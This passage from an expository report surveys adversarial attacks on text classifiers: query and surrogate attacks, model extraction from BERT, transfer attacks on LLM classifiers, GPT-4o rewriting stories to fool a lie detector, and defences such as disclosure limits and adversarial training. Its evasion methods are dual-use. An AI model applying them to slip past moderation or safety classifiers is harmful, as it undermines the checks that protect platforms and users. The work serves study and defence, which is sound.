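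|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 63 models, news | 39.6% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 176 |
| BERT, news | 19.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 178 |
| Average of 63 models, short film reviews | 79.0% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 98 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 45.1% | 58.3% | 78.5% | 98 |

On news stories, the list from six models did as well as an attack that queried the target 176 times. But the editor in this test knew a good deal about the targets, because the six models had learned from the same training data. The editor could also change up to 30% of the words, and some of the swaps were poor. One turned "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush", and another the company name "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web".

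### Working out the model from its answers

An editor can calculate a linear model's weights exactly from its confidence scores. Deleting "dreadful" from the toy review lowers confidence in "negative" from 0.953 to 0.622. In log-odds, confidence falls from 3.0 to 0.5, and the difference of 2.5 is the size of the word's weight. The editor can therefore find the weight of every word in the review by querying the model once with the original text and once with each word deleted. In a neural network, a deletion shows only what the word contributes in that text, but TextFooler needs only this to rank the words.

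An editor who sees only labels learns less, and only near the boundary. The toy review with "dire" and "slow" has a score of +0.3, so the model labels it positive. Deleting "funny" lowers the score to -0.7 and changes the label back to negative, which shows that "funny" counts towards "positive". Deleting "plot" doesn't change the label. In the original review, which scores -3.0, neither deletion would have changed the label, so the editor would have learned nothing about either word.

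Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, ran several published attacks against BERT with a limit of 100 queries per text. On news stories, the best method that used the model's confidence succeeded on 40.5%, and the best that used only its labels succeeded on 33.0%. On long film reviews the figures were 45.4% and 27.8%. On short film reviews the best label-only method did slightly better, at 63.1% against 61.7%. The methods also differ in how they search, so these gaps are only a rough measure of how much it helps to see the model's confidence.

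Seeing the gradients as well adds little to an editor's success rate when the editor uses them only to decide which words to change first. Yoo and colleagues compared a gradient ranking with two query-based rankings, one that deletes each word and one that replaces it with an unknown token. The query-based rankings did at least as well in 12 of 15 comparisons. On business reviews with embedding-based substitutes, the gradient ranking succeeded on 33.2% of texts and the deletion ranking on 33.7%. The gradient ranking used fewer queries, 55 per success compared with 189 for deletion.

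This test understates the benefit of full access because the attack still tested substitutes by querying the model, whereas HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the new word. Even so, an editor with plenty of queries can evidently recover much of what the gradients would show, so hiding the parameters mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs.

### Edits found on a surrogate model

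An editor can also avoid most queries to the target model by finding edits that work on a surrogate, a model the editor has full access to, and submitting only the finished edits to the target. This works when the two models share a weakness. A second sentiment model trained on similar film reviews would probably also have few examples of "dire" in its training data and give the word a low weight. The transfer rate measures what share of the edits that fooled the surrogate also fool the target.

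Yuan and colleagues measured how well edits transferred between 63 models trained on the same news stories, taking 500 successful edits from each. The LSTM in the table is a type of recurrent network, and the BERT family includes RoBERTa and a smaller relative, ALBERT.

| Surrogate | Target: LSTM | Target: convolutional network | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
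| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Edits transferred best between models of the same type, and more easily from BERT to the older networks than in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect, while the older networks depend on keywords. How a model splits text into tokens affected transfer even more than its architecture did. The transfer rates are slightly too high as a measure of the edits' effect because they include any story the target model would have mislabelled unedited.

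An editor cannot tell from a transfer rate which edits will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The two surrogates agreed on the outcome for only 27% of the examples that fooled at least one target. The paper concludes that predicting whether a particular example will transfer is practically impossible, even for someone who knows the target's design and training data.

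That is a serious obstacle for an editor with one attempt, but a smaller one for an editor with ten. SEP-Attack searches four surrogates together and repeats the search with different weights on them to produce varied versions of the text. It ranks versions higher if they still fool the surrogates after small further changes, on the theory that these depend less on the quirks of any one model. It then submits the ten best to the target model, and the attack counts as a success if any of them changes the label.

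Against BERT, SEP-Attack succeeded on 58.8% of news stories, 70.2% of short film reviews, 93.0% of business reviews and 99.1% of long film reviews. Liu and colleagues also tested it against three large language models that classify texts by following instructions (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), where it succeeded on 32% to 42% of news stories and 64% to 73% of business reviews. So a surrogate can be useful even when it is quite unlike its target. However, these three models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

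SEP-Attack beat two earlier transfer methods, including Yuan and colleagues' fixed list, in every test, but there are reasons to be cautious about its success rates. Nobody checked whether the edited texts kept their meaning. The BERT model was 96.7% accurate on short film reviews, where other studies report 84% to 86%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparison with older attacks also favors SEP-Attack. TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of long film reviews with 100 queries, but those reviews average about 215 words, so it would usually run out of queries while still ranking the words. On news stories, the special selection of the final ten added almost nothing to SEP-Attack's success rate, which was 58.4% without it.

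### Copying the target

A surrogate can match its target more closely if it is trained on the target's outputs. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) sent unlabelled texts to BERT classifiers and trained a copy of each, also a BERT model, on the probabilities it returned. They used as many texts as the target had been trained on, from about 7,000 blog posts to 520,000 business reviews. For the news classifier, the texts came from a different news source, and the copy labelled 90.5% of test stories correctly, compared with 94.5% for the target.

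He and colleagues used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words, then put typing errors in them. Between 35.5% and 64.9% of these edits transferred, depending on the kind of text. Using five times as many queries raised the rate on news stories from 47.5% to 53.6%. The researchers compare these rates with lower ones for three other attacks and attribute the difference to the copy. However, the other attacks seem to have used the copy too, without its gradients, and they made different kinds of edits, so the comparison can't show how much the copying itself contributed.

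He and colleagues then changed what the target returned. In one version it gave only labels, and in others they added random noise to its probabilities.

| What the target returned | Transfer rate, news | Target's accuracy, news | Transfer rate, blog posts | Target's accuracy, blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 47.5% | 94.5% | 64.9% | 97.1% |
| Labels only | 33.0% | 94.5% | 51.4% | 97.1% |
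| Probabilities with moderate noise | 35.4% | 94.3% | 52.2% | 95.4% |
| Probabilities with heavy noise | 20.0% | 76.4% | 32.8% | 62.2% |

Withholding the probabilities worked about as well as moderate noise and did not reduce accuracy. Even then, a third of the edits to news stories and half of those to blog posts transferred. Heavy noise reduced transfer much further, but it made the target mislabel 37.8% of ordinary blog posts, a larger share than the edits it was meant to stop.

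### Giving people wrong answers

Noise may work better against people, who can't train a copy of the model and have to learn from a few answers. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Mechanical Turk to edit spam templates. The filter was a simple statistical model based on 500 words and was about 91% accurate. Participants had 20 submissions per task. After each one, they learned whether the filter had blocked it and, if it hadn't, received a score for staying close to the original, but they never saw the filter's confidence. Their pay depended on their best score.

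In half of the experiment, the filter answered as usual. In the other half, it gave the opposite of its real decision in a random 10% of its answers. With these reversed answers, the average score fell from 26.87 to 20.29 on a scale from 10 to 100, a drop of 39% when measured from the bottom of the scale. The share of blocked submissions rose from 77% to 82%.

A rise of five points looks small, but random flips should have pushed the share down. If people had edited just as well as before, the filter would still have wanted to block 77% of submissions and pass 23%. After the flips, the blocked share would have been

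0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 23% = 71.6%.

The observed share was therefore about ten points higher than the flips alone would produce. The same equation also gives u, the share that the filter would have blocked without flips. Solving 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u) = 82% makes u 90%. People's real success rate fell from 23% to about 10%, and half of the submissions that got through the noisy filter did so only by luck.

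The reason is probably that most flips misled editors in the same direction. When the filter rejects nine submissions in ten, nine flips in ten make a failed edit look successful. An editor who builds on that edit is likely to fail again. Ke and colleagues' statistical model fits this explanation. A flip on the previous submission multiplied the odds of a block by about 22, and each earlier flip multiplied them by about 1.5. People still improved with practice, but more slowly, and the gap between the two groups appeared to widen over the 20 rounds.

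Flips also seem to have discouraged participants from experimenting. They changed about 48 words per submission with the normal filter and 46 with the noisy one, where fewer of the changes were substitutions. Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of all edits, while changes of one or two characters accounted for over 45%. Many of the new strings were not words, which suggests deliberate misspelling. These edits were very different from those in the film-review study, where participants had to keep the grammar intact.

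The defence is expensive. Flipping 10% of the answers turns correct decisions into wrong ones far more often than the reverse, so accuracy falls from 91% to

0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 9% = 82.8%.

One in ten legitimate messages that the filter would have delivered would also disappear. Ke and colleagues recommend adding a little noise and acknowledge that designers must weigh it against accuracy, but they tested only the 10% rate. Independent flips also offer little protection against anyone who can repeat a query, because the majority of three answers to the same text would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

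### How many words the filter reads

Some of the ten templates were much harder to disguise than others, and the difficulty rose with the share of a template's words that were among the filter's 500. In the statistical model, an increase of ten percentage points in this share multiplied the odds of a block by about 2.2. Similarly, the toy review with ten mildly negative words was harder to flip than the one that relied on "dreadful" and "boring".

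Ke and colleagues conclude that cutting the number of features, as textbooks often advise, may make a filter easier to evade. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They used the same filter throughout and varied only the templates, which can differ in many other ways, such as length and subject. With only ten templates, the estimate is less precise than the thousands of submissions make it look.

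### A list of features and one confidence figure

At the next level of knowledge, the editor has an explanation of what the model bases its decisions on. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that such explanations can help an adversary, which is one argument against publishing them. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, measured the effect of these explanations using a language model as the editor.

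The study used the same collection of true and invented life stories as the 2026 experiment on human editing. Its lie detector was a simple model that counts words and short phrases, and it was 64% accurate on unaltered stories. GPT-4o rewrote each invented story once, without feedback, to make it look true. One set of instructions described human readers who take detail as a sign of truth, while the other gave the detector's model type, its ten most important features (including "ago", "recent" and "day") and the probability it assigned to the story being true.

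| Version of the invented stories | Detector's accuracy | Invented stories detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Rewritten for human readers | 63% | 77% | 0.65 |
| Rewritten for the detector | 51% | 55% | 0.48 |

Overall accuracy understates the effect because GPT-4o did not rewrite the true stories, which made up about half of the total. The detector recognised about 46% of the true stories in every condition, so the entire drop in accuracy came from the invented stories, where the share detected fell by 25 percentage points.

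The rewrites aimed at the detector achieved this with smaller changes. Their average computed similarity to the originals was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the rewrites aimed at people. Readers who compared the stories with a summary of the event found both kinds about as realistic as the originals. However, people who rated the stories for detail could still tell true stories from invented ones slightly better than chance after the rewrites aimed at the detector, but not after those aimed at people.

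Knowing about the classifier clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show which piece of information was responsible, because the type of model, the feature list and the confidence figure always appeared together. No condition gave GPT-4o only the list, only the figure, or only the fact that the reader would be a classifier. The list seems the likelier cause, because GPT-4o couldn't tell which words to change from one confidence figure with no second attempt. Even with the list, it had to guess whether each feature counted towards "true" or "invented".

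The detector was also easy to attack with this kind of help. Ten features can describe a good part of a model that counts words, but they would describe much less of a neural network, whose response to a word depends on the words around it. Kleinberg and colleagues had a stronger detector, a fine-tuned language model with 78% accuracy, but did not test rewrites aimed at it. Its accuracy fell to 71% when an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, rewrote stories only to appear truthful to people.

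### Whether people used the highlighted words

Word saliency is more specific than a feature list because it applies to the text being edited. In the film-review study, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, participants could turn off the coloured highlighting, but the researchers did not compare people with and without it.

Mozes and colleagues later checked the recorded edits for signs of its use. They calculated three correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or -1 means a perfect one.

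| Relationship tested | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average saliency of the replaced words, and whether the label flipped | 0.26 |
| Saliency of the words replaced in a round, and the fall in confidence | 0.12 |
| Saliency of a word, and how late the person replaced it | -0.05 |

The first correlation shows that replacing influential words helped, but it is modest. Saliency accounts for about 7% of the variation in success (0.26 squared). The correlation also doesn't show whether the highlighting helped, because people who ignored the colours could have produced the same result. For example, "dreadful" strongly affects a sentiment classifier, and anyone asked to disguise a negative review would notice it without help.

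The order of the edits is better evidence, because someone who followed the colours would replace the strongest words first. That would give a clearly negative correlation, but the observed value of -0.05 is close to zero. People may have used the colours differently, such as to check a word they already had in mind. Mozes and colleagues write that people "tend to utilise word saliencies", but acknowledge in a footnote that they can't be certain anyone used them.

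Any benefit was probably small anyway, because the colours would lead an editor to "dreadful" but would not favour "dire" over "awful".

### Which levels researchers have compared

Experiments with algorithms cover the whole range of knowledge about the model, from fixed lists that need no queries to attacks that use gradients. Yoo and colleagues' test of rankings is the cleanest comparison because it changed only the source of the ranking, while most of the others also changed the search method or the kind of edit.

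Editors in these studies had three levels of information about the model. Ke and colleagues' participants saw the filter's verdict, the editors of life stories saw the model's confidence, and the editors of film reviews saw the confidence with highlighted words. The tasks differed too much for their success rates to show how much each extra piece of information helped, and no study randomly assigned people to see more or less of it. The closest evidence comes from an editing tool that cut the time contractors needed to find an adversarial example from 20 to 13 minutes, but the tool offered replacement words as well as highlighting.

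None of the studies gave people the model's gradients, its parameters or a list of its main features. Raw gradients would mean little to most editors, but a program could turn them into a ranked list of swaps. No one has tested whether a person with such a list would do better than the program alone, particularly at keeping the meaning intact.

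## Whether to tell people how a classifier judges their text

Suppose a film site uses a classifier to hide abusive reviews, and it hides one by someone who loved a thriller and called it "sick, brutal and a total killer". If the site told her which words caused the decision, she could reword the review or ask a person to overrule the classifier. The same kind of explanation would also help someone keep an insult to another reviewer visible. A list of features and one confidence figure did help GPT-4o mislead a lie detector. But secrecy offers limited protection, since edits found on a surrogate model often fool the classifier even when the site explains nothing, and secrecy has its own drawbacks.

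### The RECAST experiment

In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) gave writers an unusually full explanation of how a classifier judged their text and measured what they did with it. The researchers first surveyed 100 social media users. Among those who had lost a post to moderation, 52% said they often or always received feedback when a person had removed it, compared with 36% when an automated system had. Some asked for a tool like a spellchecker that would suggest other words.

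The resulting tool, Recast, shows the probability that a comment is toxic and updates it as the writer types. It underlines the words with the highest attention weights, which are values inside the model that roughly indicate what influenced the prediction. It also highlights words that have lower-scoring alternatives and offers those alternatives in a pop-up. Its model was a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with an AUC of 0.982.

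Fifty people recruited through Mechanical Turk each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor. They then watched a video about the tool Recast and edited four more with its help. The comments came from Wikipedia and from replies that Twitter had hidden as potentially offensive. Afterwards, 70% of participants agreed the tool helped them make comments less toxic, and 80% agreed it helped them understand how the model chose its labels.

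In a second evaluation, 1,458 other people compared comments in sets of three: an original, a version edited with the tool and a version edited without it. Three people rated each set without knowing which version was which.

| | Edited without the tool | Edited with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comments the model still called toxic | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Toxicity according to human readers | lower | higher |
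| Original meaning kept, according to readers | 60% | 60% |

The tool therefore reduced the model's toxicity labels by about three quarters, but readers found comments edited with it more toxic on average than comments edited without it. Both groups of edits kept the meaning equally often, so the difference is unlikely to come from unaided editors writing about something else.

Wright and colleagues also compared readers' toxicity ratings of each comment before and after editing. The two ratings were unrelated without the tool (a rank correlation of -0.03) and weakly related with it (0.15), although the latter correlation was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think people who used the tool made fewer mild comments worse but were also less likely to improve the worst ones much. These people may have stopped editing once the score was low, since replacing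 the word that raised it takes less effort than rethinking a hostile comment.

They conclude that the model stops being a good judge of toxicity once people tailor their text to it. They connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is probably because the model reacted more to individual words than to meaning and penalised slang, as several participants noticed. One participant tried an affectionate sentence containing a swear word, which scored 100% for toxicity, and a politely phrased wish for someone's death, which scored 2%.

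The comparison is weaker because participants always used the tool second. By then they had edited four comments, and tired people may accept the first suggestion that lowers the score. Fatigue could explain some of the higher toxicity that readers saw. Task order is a poor explanation for the fall from 9.9% to 2.4%, since participants received no scores in the first round and so couldn't have learned from it how the model scores text. Giving half of the participants the tool first would have made the comparison fairer.

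The published margins of error, 1.4 and 2.6 points, are also too narrow. They fit a sample of about 486 sets, which is how many 1,458 raters would cover with three raters per set if each rated one set. But 50 people editing four comments in each condition can produce only 200 different edits per condition, and a sample of 200 gives margins of about 2 and 4 points. The difference in the model's labels remains after this correction. The study still can't show which part of the tool produced it, because the score, the highlighting and the suggestions always appeared together.

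### A game with a published rule

RECAST shows how people behaved with one classifier. A field called strategic classification asks what its owner should do if people will respond to whatever rule the owner announces. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (-1) each input. Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the y that maximises

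f(y) − c(x, y).

Contestant's payoff is -1 for rejection and +1 for acceptance, a difference of 2. Contestant therefore changes a rejected input only if the smallest penalty for turning it into an accepted one is less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

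A film site might similarly want to feature reviews by people who have watched the film. Suppose that those reviewers always mention at least ten concrete details and other reviewers mention fewer. If being featured is worth 2 units of effort and copying a detail from someone else's summary takes 0.5, then adding three details to get featured is worthwhile because it takes 1.5, but adding four is not because it takes 2.

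| Details in the original | Watched the film? | Secret threshold of 10, no edits | Published threshold of 10 | Published threshold of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 8 | no | rejected | featured after adding 2 | rejected |
| 9 | no | rejected | featured after adding 1 | rejected |
| 10 | yes | featured | featured | featured after adding 3 |
| 12 | yes | featured | featured | featured after adding 1 |
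| 14 | yes | featured | featured | featured |
| **Correct decisions** | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Publishing the original threshold lets two people who haven't seen the film pass. Raising it to 13 restores full accuracy, because 13 is slightly higher than those two can score. But two honest reviewers must now pad reviews that were already good enough.

All the edits so far have been gaming, which changes the features without changing the truth about the writer. Real improvement changes both. Suppose a reviewer can instead watch the film, which takes 1.2 units of effort, and then add as many details as necessary. With a published threshold of 10, the reviewer with eight details still copies two more, which takes 1.0 unit. The one with six watches the film, because copying four more would take 2.0. At a threshold of 13, watching takes less effort than copying for all three reviewers who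 haven't seen the film. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) analyses this kind of choice and finds that if improvement takes enough effort, everyone who acts at all games the rule. Changing the threshold changes who takes which action, but the general pattern depends on how much effort the two actions take and how effective they are.

A RECAST user who removes an insult improves the text, while one who rewords the insult so that the model rates it as harmless is gaming the classifier. Only the rewording is an adversarial edit, because removing the insult changes the text's correct label. The model's confidence that the text is toxic falls in both cases, so the classifier's owner can't use that score to distinguish them.

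Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for certain cost functions, including those in which the cost of each state doesn't depend on how someone reached it, as with the number of books. For general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

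This remedy works less well when easy edits can change the label. In the toy sentiment model, for instance, a writer can replace "dreadful" with "dire" in a second. If anyone can cross the threshold that easily, raising it mainly adds work for honest writers. A published rule is safer when it relies on something that is hard to fake. For example, a spammer who removes a link to malware can no longer use the message to send readers to it.

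### When secrecy makes the classifier worse

People who don't know a rule will guess it, so keeping the threshold at 10 and telling nobody may work less well than the table suggests. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an owner who has prepared for gaming, as with the threshold of 13, and then keeps the rule secret. It defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their guess of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule.

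Suppose the site's threshold is 13 details and reviewers guess that it is 11. The honest reviewer with 10 details adds one, the honest reviewer with 12 changes nothing, and the site now rejects both. It still rejects the dishonest reviewers, so it gets four of six decisions right instead of all six, and the price of opacity is 33 percentage points.

The general result depends on the share of people whose outcome differs between the secret and the public rule. Call this share E. It consists of people whom only the public rule classifies correctly, P, and people whom only the secret rule classifies correctly, Q. Then

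E = P + Q, and price of opacity = P − Q = E − 2Q.

The public rule misclassifies everyone in Q, so Q can't exceed that rule's error rate. Secrecy therefore makes the classifier worse whenever E is more than twice that error rate. In the example, E is one third and the public rule makes no errors.

A good guess at a hidden rule may not help much. People change their features only enough to cross the threshold they expect, so if their guess is slightly too low, they all end up just short of the real one. In one simulation with a single feature, the added error from hiding the rule levelled off at about 30 points, even though the guessed rule was almost identical to the real one.

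Ghalme and colleagues also ran a simulation using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. Keeping the rule secret lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a public rule. Applicants with few contacts on the platform's social network had less to learn from. One would have been approved without changing her details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused loans, so she changed them and was refused too.

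Secrecy can also help. If the site keeps its unadjusted threshold of 10 and reviewers guess 14, those with eight and nine details give up, and all six decisions are correct. Publishing the threshold would have caused two errors, so the price of opacity is negative. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price in one of their simulations. Their warning applies most directly to owners who raise the threshold to counter gaming by people who know it, but then keep it secret. An owner who could predict people's guesses could adjust the rule to account for them.

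Hiding a classifier's rule can also lead to more mistakes when the rule changes over time. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each older rule relative to the one that followed it. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. This bound assumes an unfavourable sequence of people, so typical losses could be much smaller.

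The owner can also disclose part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the owner announce a set of possible rules that must include the real one, within limits set by a regulator. They assume that people are cautious and change their features only if the result would pass every rule in the set. If the film site uses a threshold of 10 and announces that it lies between 10 and 14, the reviewers with eight, nine and ten details add nothing, and the one with ten is still featured. The reviewer with 12 adds two unneeded details. All six decisions are correct, and the reviewers spend less total effort than with a published threshold of 13.

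Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the best amount of disclosure often lies between full secrecy and full publication. Enlarging a given set never makes it easier to be certain of passing, but an owner with more freedom to choose the set may find one that burdens people less. The result depends on people being cautious, because a reviewer willing to gamble would add one or two details and hope for a low threshold.

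All of these results come from mathematical models or simulated behaviour, and they assume that people know how much effort a change takes and respond sensibly. RECAST observed real people editing text but didn't test a secret rule. The models do show that hiding a rule doesn't always protect its accuracy, but they can't establish how much the owner of a particular text classifier should reveal.

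### What European law requires

An online platform in the European Union can't stay completely silent about how it judges users' text. The main law is the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022. It sets out several duties that apply when a platform moderates what people post.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in the terms and conditions |
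| 15 | Report at least once a year on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate |
| 17 | Give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for a restriction |
| 20 | Offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision |
| 21 | Accept users' right to take a dispute to a certified outside body |

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, stop payments or suspend an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term that the post allegedly broke, and the user's options for redress. Where applicable, it must also disclose whether automated tools detected the post or helped make the decision. If the user complains, suitably qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which can't be decided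 by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to an outside body, whose decision isn't binding, and they can still go to court.

Article 17 doesn't require providers to give a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much spam, when they have no electronic contact details for the user, or when an authority orders the removal. Small companies don't have to publish yearly reports or offer a complaints system unless they run a very large platform.

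Article 17's list of required contents doesn't mention a confidence score, a threshold or the words that most influenced a model. The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and the phrase "facts and circumstances" leaves room for argument about how much detail that means. But a platform could tell the thriller reviewer that an automated tool had flagged her post as abusive, cite the relevant term of service and quote the passage, without giving her a live score like Recast's.

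Recent enforcement has focused on whether people can use these rights at all. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta appeared to be failing in its duty to let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). One promise is to put the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks. Users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

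CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that the commitments spared Meta a fine in that case. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. None of this settles how closely a statement of reasons must describe a model's workings.

### Different explanations for different purposes

The case for disclosure depends on what the writer needs to do. To contest a decision, the thriller reviewer needs to know which rule she allegedly broke and which passage was flagged. She can then explain to a person that "killer" was praise. An abusive writer gains little from the same process, because a person will recognise an insult whatever score the model gives it.

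A live score helps writers reword a text more than it helps them contest a decision, which makes it riskier than a statement of reasons. It gives immediate feedback on every attempt, while a statement of reasons follows a decision on one finished text. A live score can also serve honest writers badly, because someone whose dialect the model wrongly treats as toxic can get a post through by giving up that dialect, which leaves the model's error in place. Wright and colleagues recognise this problem, and their tool includes a form for reporting mistakes.

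Disclosure also lets outsiders find faults that the owner has missed. Recast's users, without any technical training, discovered during a short paid task that the model depended on single words. However, auditors can find such faults without every writer seeing a score. The Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to platforms' data, and in July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X to improve that access (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). But researchers with access to data may still lack access to the classifier, and an audit doesn't restore a removed review.

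Opponents of secrecy add that it rarely lasts. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit records to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Wright and colleagues similarly defend releasing their tool by arguing that people who want to mislead such models already do so by trial and error. But they built in safeguards against its use on explicit hate speech and warn that wide deployment could help people acting in bad faith.

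That warning is consistent with the experiments in which hiding a model's probabilities made edits transfer less often but didn't prevent transfer entirely. Restricting information can be worthwhile if it makes attacks slower or more expensive, even if the rule can't be kept secret permanently. Withholding the reason for a decision is harder to justify, because a wrongly flagged writer loses the means to contest it and an attacker may still learn the rule through repeated attempts.

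The evidence is therefore stronger for giving people specific reasons and access to a human reviewer than for giving everyone a live score. A direct test would randomly assign writers to receive a reason, a score or highlighted words, and would include both wrongly and correctly flagged texts. RECAST came closest, but its participants edited other people's comments and had no decision of their own to contest.

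## Training classifiers on adversarial edits

Keeping a classifier's workings secret leaves its weak points in place. To remove them, a developer can use adversarial training, which means searching for adversarial edits before anyone else does and training the classifier on the edited texts with their correct labels.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters, θ, that make the average loss on the training texts as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each text with the worst version that an editor may produce:

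min over θ of the average, over all training texts (x, y), of [ max over x′ in A(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ].

Here A(x) is again the set of allowed versions and J is the loss, −ln P(y | x′), so the inner maximization finds the strongest adversarial edit, x*. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to make that edit less harmful. Training has to alternate between the two steps because changing the parameters can change which edit is worst.

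In the toy sentiment model, the original review has a loss of 0.05, and the version with "dire" and "slow" has a loss of 0.85. More training on the original can't correct the weights of "dire" and "slow", because that review contains neither word. The edited version contains both and also has a stronger effect on the weights. For a negative review, the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's weight is 1 minus the confidence, which is 0.574 for the edited version and 0.047 for the original. If training moves "dire" from −0.4 to −2.0 and "slow" from −0.3 to −1.2, the edited review scores −2.2, and the model classifies it as negative with a confidence of 0.90.

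Training on adversarial edits corrects the weights of only the words that appeared in those edits. If "grim" and "plodding" have weights of −0.2 and −0.3 and no training edit used them, an editor can still use them to raise the score to +0.5 and flip the label. A neural network may do better, because similar words have similar embeddings and correcting one can affect the others.

Finding the true inner maximum would mean testing every allowed version of a text, which could be billions for a single review. Practical methods look for a high-loss edit rather than the worst one, and they differ mainly in how they search.

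### Generating edited texts

The simplest method attacks a trained classifier once, adds the successful edits to the training data and trains again. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this and other defences under the same limits on the attacks in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021). On long film reviews, retraining raised BERT's accuracy from 10.3% to 19.0% under TextFooler, but only from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack. The added texts show the old classifier's weak points, but the retrained one may have others.

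A developer can avoid this by generating new edits during training. Because attacks such as TextFooler are slow, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T, a faster attack that ranks words by gradient and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

Yoo and Qi attacked a fifth of the texts to generate new edits before each of three passes through the training data. With 20,000 long reviews, that means 4,000 attacks per pass, which take about 7 hours at A2T's measured speed and 19 at TextFooler's. Attacking a larger share did not make the classifier more robust.

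They then attacked the trained BERT classifiers with A2T and with four methods not used in training. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Long reviews, ordinary training | Long reviews, A2T training | Short reviews, ordinary training | Short reviews, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
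| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |

On long reviews, the training gave useful protection against all five attacks. On short reviews, it barely affected three of the four attacks not used in training. On business reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. Yoo and Qi describe the transfer to other attacks as a success, but the results support this much better for long reviews than for short ones.

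Testing a defence on old adversarial examples can make it look much stronger than it is. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler edits of long reviews that had fooled the ordinary classifier, and the A2T-trained classifier labelled 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler searched for new edits against the trained classifier, it succeeded on 66% of the reviews.

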